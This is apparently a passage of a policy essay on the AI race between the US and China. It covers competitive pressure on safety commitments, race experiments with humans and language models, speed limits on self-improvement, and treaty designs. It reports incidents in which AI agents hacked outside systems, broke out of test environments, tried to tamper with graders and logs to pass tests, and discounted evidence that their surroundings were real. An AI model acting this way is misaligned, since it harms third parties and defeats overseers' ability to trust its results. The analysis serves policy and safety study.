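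People who want both export controls and full speed need to explain how the two fit together. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips and models, the United States has room to slow down. If they don't, slowing down puts the American lead at risk, but export controls can't protect that lead for long. Amodei's position is more coherent, since he would use controls to lengthen the lead and use some of the extra time to work on safety.

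The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang objects that Amodei wants China's eventual cooperation while trying to cut off its chips and widen the American lead. Beijing wants the chip controls eased, so a policy that allows more time for safety may also delay the global coordination that is the third step of Amodei's plan.

*America First* suggests that American labs could also slow down and stay ahead by releasing new capabilities more slowly while their internal progress continued. This would give developers who distill American models less to train on. But it would do little to prevent loss of control, which could begin with a system that a company uses only for its own research.

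### A rival's victory and the winner's control

Aschenbrenner's case against a Chinese victory rests more on the permanence of the dictatorship that could follow than on its cruelty. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Robots that obeyed one leader would remove that check. He says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and wants a society that can still discover its mistakes. Nobody could later correct such a dictatorship, which is the best reason to think the third premise is true.

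*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government's treatment of its own people doesn't make it a threat to others, and that a country should be judged by whether it is aggressive. The distinction is fair, but Aschenbrenner also points to Beijing's designs on Taiwan, and permanent repression inside China would be terrible even if it never spread. A bigger difficulty is that the argument requires an American victory to be good, or at least much better than a Chinese one, even though an American president could use the same obedient robots.

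It is also unclear whether the winner would control the AI it built. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. Aschenbrenner argues that a leader with a two-year lead could stop for six months at a critical point to work on safety, while a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". The present lead, perhaps four to nine months, is much closer to two months than to two years. Even a longer lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and a government that has raced for years out of fear may not feel safe enough to stop.

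Recent events have also made AI look harder to control. In the incident that helped change Amodei's mind, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, thinks research on deceptive AI has weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

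US government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. One could cite this large difference to argue that American developers are at least more careful than Chinese ones, but it concerns misuse by customers. It doesn't show that any developer could keep control of a self-improving system.

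### Adoption and resilience

A country might also reach advanced AI first and still do worse. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper from July, Jackson (2026) borrows political scientist Jeffrey Ding's distinction between a sprint to advanced AI and a marathon of putting it to use. The benefits arrive over years, as do the harms from accidents, misuse and lost jobs. The country that accumulates the most benefit after subtracting those harms does best in the marathon.

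Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5 percent lower than the winner's. Suppose AI brings the winner benefits of 100 a year and costs of 90. The runner-up gets the same technology two years later and manages the risks a little better, so its costs are 85.5. The runner-up then gains 14.5 a year while the winner gains 10, so its total gain overtakes the winner's about six and a half years after the winner starts. If the winner's costs were 102 and the runner-up's were still 5 percent lower, the winner would lose 2 a year and the runner-up would gain 3.1.

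The result depends on costs being nearly as large as benefits. If the winner's costs were only 20, the runner-up would need 162 years to overtake it. The calculation also assumes that the winner can't use its head start to keep the technology from others. If the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, the runner-up would have no chance to catch up. Jackson's argument is best read as advice for a world in which AI is valuable, prone to accidents and hard to monopolise. Today's world looks something like that. In a 2026 survey he cites of companies already using AI, almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

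Anthropic partly agrees. It rejects the idea that the race has a finish line and concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. But it considers model capability most important, because it expects armed forces to deploy new capabilities "in weeks, not years". A military lead can be dangerous even if civilian adoption is slow.

### Which premises the argument needs

The argument still works with a weaker version of the second premise, but a smaller prize justifies less risk. It needs the fourth premise, because a country doesn't win by building a system that escapes its control. People who want America to go as fast as possible accept the fifth premise, while others, such as Amodei, reject it but still want America to stay ahead.

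The argument depends on the fifth premise more than it may appear. Suppose racing carries a 15 percent chance of losing control and pacing carries 5 percent. If control holds, the United States comes first 90 percent of the time when it races and 60 percent when it paces. Racing is then the better choice if a Chinese victory is at least about a third as bad as losing control, with both measured against an American victory. Now suppose China slows down as well, so that the United States comes first 80 percent of the time when it paces. Racing is then the better choice only if a Chinese victory is at least about 95 percent as bad as losing control, so someone could fear the Chinese government a great deal and still prefer pacing.

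The table lists evidence that should move a fair-minded reader.

| Premise | Would strengthen it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival will build it anyway | A Chinese state effort to gather chips and power for superintelligence | Still no such effort after AI has visibly automated research |
| The advantage will last | Followers falling further behind by the calendar as AI speeds up research | Followers matching each new model within months |
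| A rival's victory would be much worse | Beijing using AI to coerce its neighbours | An American government using AI to escape elections and courts |
| The winner keeps control | Tests that reliably predict how new systems behave in use | Worse incidents as systems become more capable |
| Slowing down forfeits the lead | Chinese models improving as fast as before when American ones slow down | Chinese progress slowing along with American progress |

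The November chip rule may provide some of this evidence. If Chinese progress slows noticeably once companies lose remote access to American chips, the United States probably has more room to slow down than the fifth premise implies. A crackdown on distillation is under way at the same time, which will complicate the test.

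## Evidence that competition weakens safety

The models of racing predict that a close rival makes a developer less careful. The clearest evidence would be a case in which a developer dropped or shortened a safety measure soon after a rival's move, with no better explanation for the change. Such cases are hard to find because outsiders see few safety decisions, and because every frontier developer has rivals, so there is none without rivals to use as a comparison.

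### Shorter tests and weaker promises

By April 2025, OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for testing a new model's safety from months to days, according to a Financial Times report cited in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called this reckless. Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

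A few days later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave another explanation for faster testing. The company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it had built automated tests to keep up. A week may well be enough to test a small update to a model that has already been tested at length. But this doesn't address the complaint about biological weapons or explain why OpenAI was in such a hurry to release. City AM says the company was racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, but doesn't link the cut in testing time to any particular move by them. The reports are fairly good evidence that OpenAI tested less, since they come partly from testers, but weaker evidence that its rivals were the reason.

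The updated framework also has a rule about rivals. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. Before doing so, it must:

- confirm that the risks have really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

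This makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI protects fewer people by refusing the same request. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second system that might escape adds to the danger from the first. The rule would do no harm if every developer followed it, since nobody would cut safeguards first. But one careless developer could lead the others to weaken theirs, much like the most reckless player in Polborn's model. The rule is evidence that OpenAI expected this kind of pressure, but not that the company has given in to it.

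Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also took persuasion out of the framework, so it no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The company said it would handle persuasion through other rules, including limits on political campaigning with its products. No rival's move obviously explains this change, and companies can narrow their safety commitments for reasons unrelated to a race.

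Anthropic's case comes closer to the standard. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out which safeguards a model would need at each capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

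In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) put more weight on other problems. It said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that there was little political support in Washington for regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

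These explanations partly involve competition. Anthropic could not determine how dangerous its models were in biology, partly because laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models existed by the time the studies ended. A developer without rivals could have waited for the results. It could also have paused until better security became possible, as the old policy required.

Anthropic still had reasons to blame its rivals, since doing so makes a broken promise look more necessary. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. He finds the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, oversimplified but not wrong, which seems fair. This is the best documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, though Anthropic gave up a promise about the future and kept the safeguards against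 chemical and biological weapons that it had activated in May 2025.

### Testimony and the statement against Anthropic

People inside the companies also describe this pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for government support for tools to slow automated AI development. The statement describes each company as being under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories include Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Because they see decisions that outsiders don't, their agreement across rival companies is some evidence that the pressure is real. But a company that won't slow down alone isn't necessarily skipping tests, and the statement doesn't describe any safety measure that a company dropped.

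When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September, he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. City AM describes that policy as setting out when to slow development, but seven months earlier Anthropic had given up its unilateral commitment to pause.

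On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories range from safety researchers to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

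*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges against Anthropic: that it presents self-improvement to investors as an advantage while warning of its dangers, that it dropped its commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Only the second charge concerns a dropped safety measure, and it was already public. The breadth of the coalition makes the criticism harder to dismiss as one faction's complaint, but it is not evidence of why Anthropic acted as it did.

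Amodei defended the company's record in his second essay on pacing, published the same month. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He said its strategy was to show that responsible practices work and to make rivals adopt them, not to rush to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence too, and drawing others into the race. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. He identifies a real drawback of the strategy, but a company far behind the leaders might find it harder to attract the researchers and customers whose choices put pressure on rivals.

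### Models that attacked real systems

Between 7 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to steal the test's solutions. About 700 agents took part, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

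OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September the company disclosed a fourth case, which its first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The UK AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

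Misconfiguration explains some of this. In Anthropic's four cases, the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers in the British case gave the model internet access deliberately, so misconfiguration doesn't explain that case. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI's agents got out, because they hacked through the barriers around them.

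An open connection also can't explain why a model attacks. Anthropic at first thought its models had mistaken real targets for part of the simulation, and it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company abandoned that explanation in September and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

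Training is a more likely cause of the behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for passing tests, which may teach them to seek a passing score by any means available. This explanation is an inference. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of the agents' activity, according to a copy of their report (beSpacific, 2026).

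Haste could explain both causes. A company in a hurry might check its test environments less thoroughly, or train agents on tasks that are quicker to build but easier to cheat at. But nobody has shown that anyone skipped a check to save time. The main model in the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a launch deadline is an unlikely explanation, although the company may still have felt pressure to do its research quickly. The incidents also happened during tests of dangerous capabilities, which a company that cared only about speed might have skipped. Testers had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

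The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so one company's carelessness is a poor explanation. The cause could be competition or training, since all these companies compete and use similar training methods. METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of the worst cases. If investigators examined schedules and staffing as well as the models' reasoning, they could provide the evidence about haste that is missing so far.

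In the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased prototype harmed another company, which can't happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model of secret progress.

### Evidence of restraint

Competition does not always stop companies from holding back a model they could sell. In 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a public release. *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) reports that outsiders then apparently gained access to the model. Holding back a release also does little to slow a race to automate research if the company still uses the model internally.

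The incidents may also have led to a pause. According to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic temporarily halted AI training after its models broke into outside systems. If so, a frontier company stopped training while rivals were close behind. But the source is an AI-generated summary that doesn't give the length of the halt, so it is weak evidence.

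Some safety practices have spread between rivals. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its 2023 policy, and that such frameworks later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws could make the practices harder to abandon. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and Europe, although it still treats its own framework as the foundation.

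In the summer of 2026, by contrast, openness spread from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed its incident first, and Anthropic followed. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate on its premises, and Anthropic then signed an eight-week agreement with METR that covered transcripts and staff interviews. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, whether or not its rivals did the same. Anthropic's new policy also requires it to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. These measures burden companies much less than a pause would, but they could make a pause easier to verify.

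Amodei says recruitment spreads good practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Recruitment can spread only the practices that candidates notice and care about, and the same limit applies to customers.

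Competition can also spread weaker standards. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Rivalry for contracts and changing views of national security are both possible reasons, and not everyone regards military work as a failure of safety.

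Competition alone can't explain why some companies improved between editions of the index while others got worse. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment with a broader set of tests and more outside testing.

The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all behind the leaders. This fits the idea that followers take more risks, but the grades could also have other explanations. Smaller companies have less money for safety, and Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own controls. Meta was also behind the leaders, but it improved. The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral judge, since its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic.

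### An experiment with people

Experiments can hold constant much of what varies between real companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played rival companies in a game based on a 2020 model by Han and colleagues. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds.

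A player who chose Safe earned 1 point if the opponent also chose Safe and 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner, or each tied player, could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the 60 percent maximum, someone who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

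The table shows what a player could expect if both players made the same choice in every round, calculated from these rules.

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a 10 percent maximum, there is no dilemma, because two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. The two higher levels look like a stag hunt, except that players could change their choice every round, and a single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe. In a nine-round race with the 60 percent maximum, that move raised a player's expected payoff from 59 to 103. For a player with no rival and a guaranteed prize, the same move would lower it from 109 to 103. Competition therefore gave players a strong reason to take a risk they would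 otherwise avoid.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished: 97 with the 10 percent maximum, 104 with 60 percent and 139 with 90 percent. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions, that people would play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and that general attitudes to risk would predict people's choices. The results supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often at 10 percent, but the researchers added that group after seeing the earlier results, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

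The clearest of the other patterns was that people copied their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. This fits models in which each side shows restraint only while the other does. It is still a correlation, because each choice also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

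The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just played Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the difference was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. After playing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead chose Unsafe more often than those who were behind. Falling behind had no clear effect when these situations were analysed together.

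The experiment also can't show that competition made people less careful, because everyone had a rival. It needed a comparison group of lone players who were sure of the prize. In addition, reckless winners could lose only their own earnings, while the theory is mostly about disasters that would hurt everyone.

### The same game with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the game in pairs and collected 60 records of play from each model (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

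| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to that of people, but it played differently. People varied widely, from cautious players to consistently reckless ones, while most models kept to a few patterns. The best predictor of play was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

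Some models may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues questioned an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but the researchers did not report the same check for the seven models in the table.

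They also ran races with three to five players. Adding players had no consistent effect on how often models chose Unsafe, so the results don't help settle whether a larger field is more dangerous. The description of the company's executive mattered far more. While in the lead, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 6 percent of the time when the prompt gave the executive a low appetite for risk, and 63 percent of the time when the appetite was high. Without any description, the model took more risks when it was last than when it was ahead, as the theory of desperate followers predicts. With the risk-loving executive, it took more risks when it was ahead. Because one sentence in the prompt can reverse this result, it is very weak evidence about how companies behave in a race.

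## Agreements to slow development and how compliance could be checked

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, calls for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development in case the world needs them. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that labs should start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

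In September Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

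The first step has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

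### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Amodei notes only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a deal to limit output as one of the clearest violations. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to release stronger models before June, they would be withholding better products from their customers.

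Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public, and the court answered that nobody can defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The case for agreeing to slow AI development is much the same, because it also holds that competition endangers the public.

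A company can still slow down alone or because it sees a rival doing so, since competition law prohibits agreements, not parallel behaviour. The unspoken restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model is therefore probably legal as long as nobody arranges it. Rivals can usually share safety research and lobby together for a law. A law that imposed the same waiting period on all of them would also remove the legal problem, because they would no longer need an agreement.

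The government can also permit some coordination between companies. In 2020, the US emergency agency, FEMA, used the Defense Production Act to let makers and distributors of medical supplies work together during the pandemic. An administration that wants AI companies to go faster is unlikely to let them coordinate a slowdown.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose self-regulation instead. On 29 September the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models:

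- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

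The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted no limit on how fast they develop AI. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws may eventually make sense. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the matter as more or less settled.

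Basu cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team would not have solved this problem, since people inside the company had already given the warnings. An outside auditor and a board committee might have, if they saw the warnings and could overrule the executives. Either kind of evaluator could be called "independent", but one with a staff badge is much more likely to see such warnings than one who reads a report prepared by management.

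### Fourteen days

By November Amodei wanted Congress to go further, and he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power over the pace of the frontier. The assessments would cover models that a company uses only internally, and the government could block the training or internal use of a model as well as its release. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to set stricter rules in most areas.

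Amodei's proposed speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January.

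In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days almost too short to be worth discussing. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point of no return. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and he calls even that optimistic because it assumes that nothing advances during a wait.

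That assumption makes a big difference. While the new model waits, the old one keeps doing research. If each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, the old model does in 14 days what the new one would do in about nine. Each 14-day wait therefore delays research by less than five days, and six waits delay it by about 28 days.

A much more detailed model gives a similar result. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives these figures as medians of wide distributions. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The estimates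 rest on the generous assumption that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027. A company might instead train a series of slightly better models, none of which counts as a significant advance.

The six-week delay to pretraining comes out worst. In the group's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the rest of the company's research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Lotz quotes Amodei, who calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Amodei is describing Anthropic's sacrifice, while the model estimates the benefit to the world. If the lead is three months, Anthropic risked half of it to postpone dangerous capabilities by a few days. A rule for the whole industry would be a much better trade-off, since no company would lose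 its place.

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. He wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and use the occasion to raise awareness. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The two disagree mainly about whether anyone can build AI safely, so a longer waiting period would not bring them much closer to agreement.

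Lifland supports most of the proposed law but thinks its goals are too modest. He expects that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with Beijing. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research than have officials block models that seem too dangerous. A cap is more practical because counting chips is easier than judging risk, and the science of judging risk is still poor.

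### Suspicion of the companies' motives

When the leaders of a race want everyone to slow down, people naturally suspect self-interest. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the concern about safety is genuine but considers it fair to ask whether it also serves the companies' interests. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself.

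Whether slowing development protects incumbents depends on the rule. A waiting period on models that advance the frontier burdens the leader and gives followers time to catch up. Compulsory audits favour large companies, because a small developer would pay nearly as much for them out of a much smaller budget. Lawmakers could remove much of this disadvantage by exempting developers below a certain size, without weakening the limits on the companies that matter most.

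China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to a TechRadar article that is also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay had made that charge easier to make by describing a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world and supporting continued export controls. But he also asked for coordination with China, and companies that were simply trying to win would be unlikely to ask their own government to restrain them. Chinese officials can't read his intentions, though, and an American slowdown that required some sacrifice would be better evidence of good faith than an essay. This is one reason Lifland wants a pause before the negotiations.

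### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, and the Chinese and U.S. governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next round will be in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except for one term. The American version announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese version refers to AI in both places. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text came out a day later and didn't use it. Trump has since ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence"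 instead of "artificial intelligence", so a future treaty that banned superintelligence would appear, in official American usage, to ban every chatbot.

The incident channel could still be useful. If a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for an American cyberattack. A quick call could prevent retaliation if the company responsible had told its government and Beijing believed the explanation. The channel doesn't oblige either side to slow down, and the governments have not published a definition of an incident.

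The planned AI communication channel between China and the US has little political commitment behind it. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes a summit with few breakthroughs, where Xi stressed human control of AI. It also reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

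### Two designs for a binding deal

A draft treaty from November 2025, written by a group of researchers, is one of two plans that Lifland suggests as a basis for negotiation. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China and prohibit the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. Countries could keep using existing AI. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, far below the size of today's largest, and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored data centres. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The researchers accept that this would hurt industry and financial markets, but they think racing would be worse.

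It is unclear why China would sign a ban of this kind, since the United States would stay ahead if both countries stopped where they are. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to sharply restrict trade with China to bring it to a mutual agreement.

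The earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma illustrates how strong such a threat must be. With a 10 percent risk of disaster, a shared race was worth 2.5 to each side, racing alone 7 and joint restraint 6. If a deal that froze the American lead were worth only 2 to China, China would prefer the shared race, but a trade penalty of just over 0.5 for refusing would be enough to make it sign.

Keeping China in the deal would take much more. Once the United States had stopped, China could get 7 by racing in secret, so the penalty for cheating would have to exceed 5. If inspectors caught only half of cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 10. If the deal were fairer and worth 6 to China, a penalty of just over 1 would be enough with perfect inspection, or just over 2 if inspectors caught half. Better terms and better inspection both reduce the penalty needed, and they are probably easier to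 arrange than larger threats.

Trade threats also hurt the country that makes them. China dominates the refining of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and it restricted exports of them in 2025. At the September summit the two governments agreed to ease tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. A president who has just agreed to that, and who doesn't think the danger is real, is unlikely to risk a trade war over the pace of AI research.

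The two proposals complement each other, since the draft treaty sets out what to forbid and how to check it, and Goldstein and Salib offer a reason to comply. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the international body against money laundering, suggests a less ambitious agreement than either. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which work would slow or stop when the signs appeared. This should be easier to negotiate than a permanent limit, but it would be harder to enforce because each side could argue that a sign had not quite appeared.

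### Counting chips

Inspectors could check how many chips a country has, what they are used for, how capable its models are, and how fast its research is progressing. The later items matter more for safety but are harder to measure.

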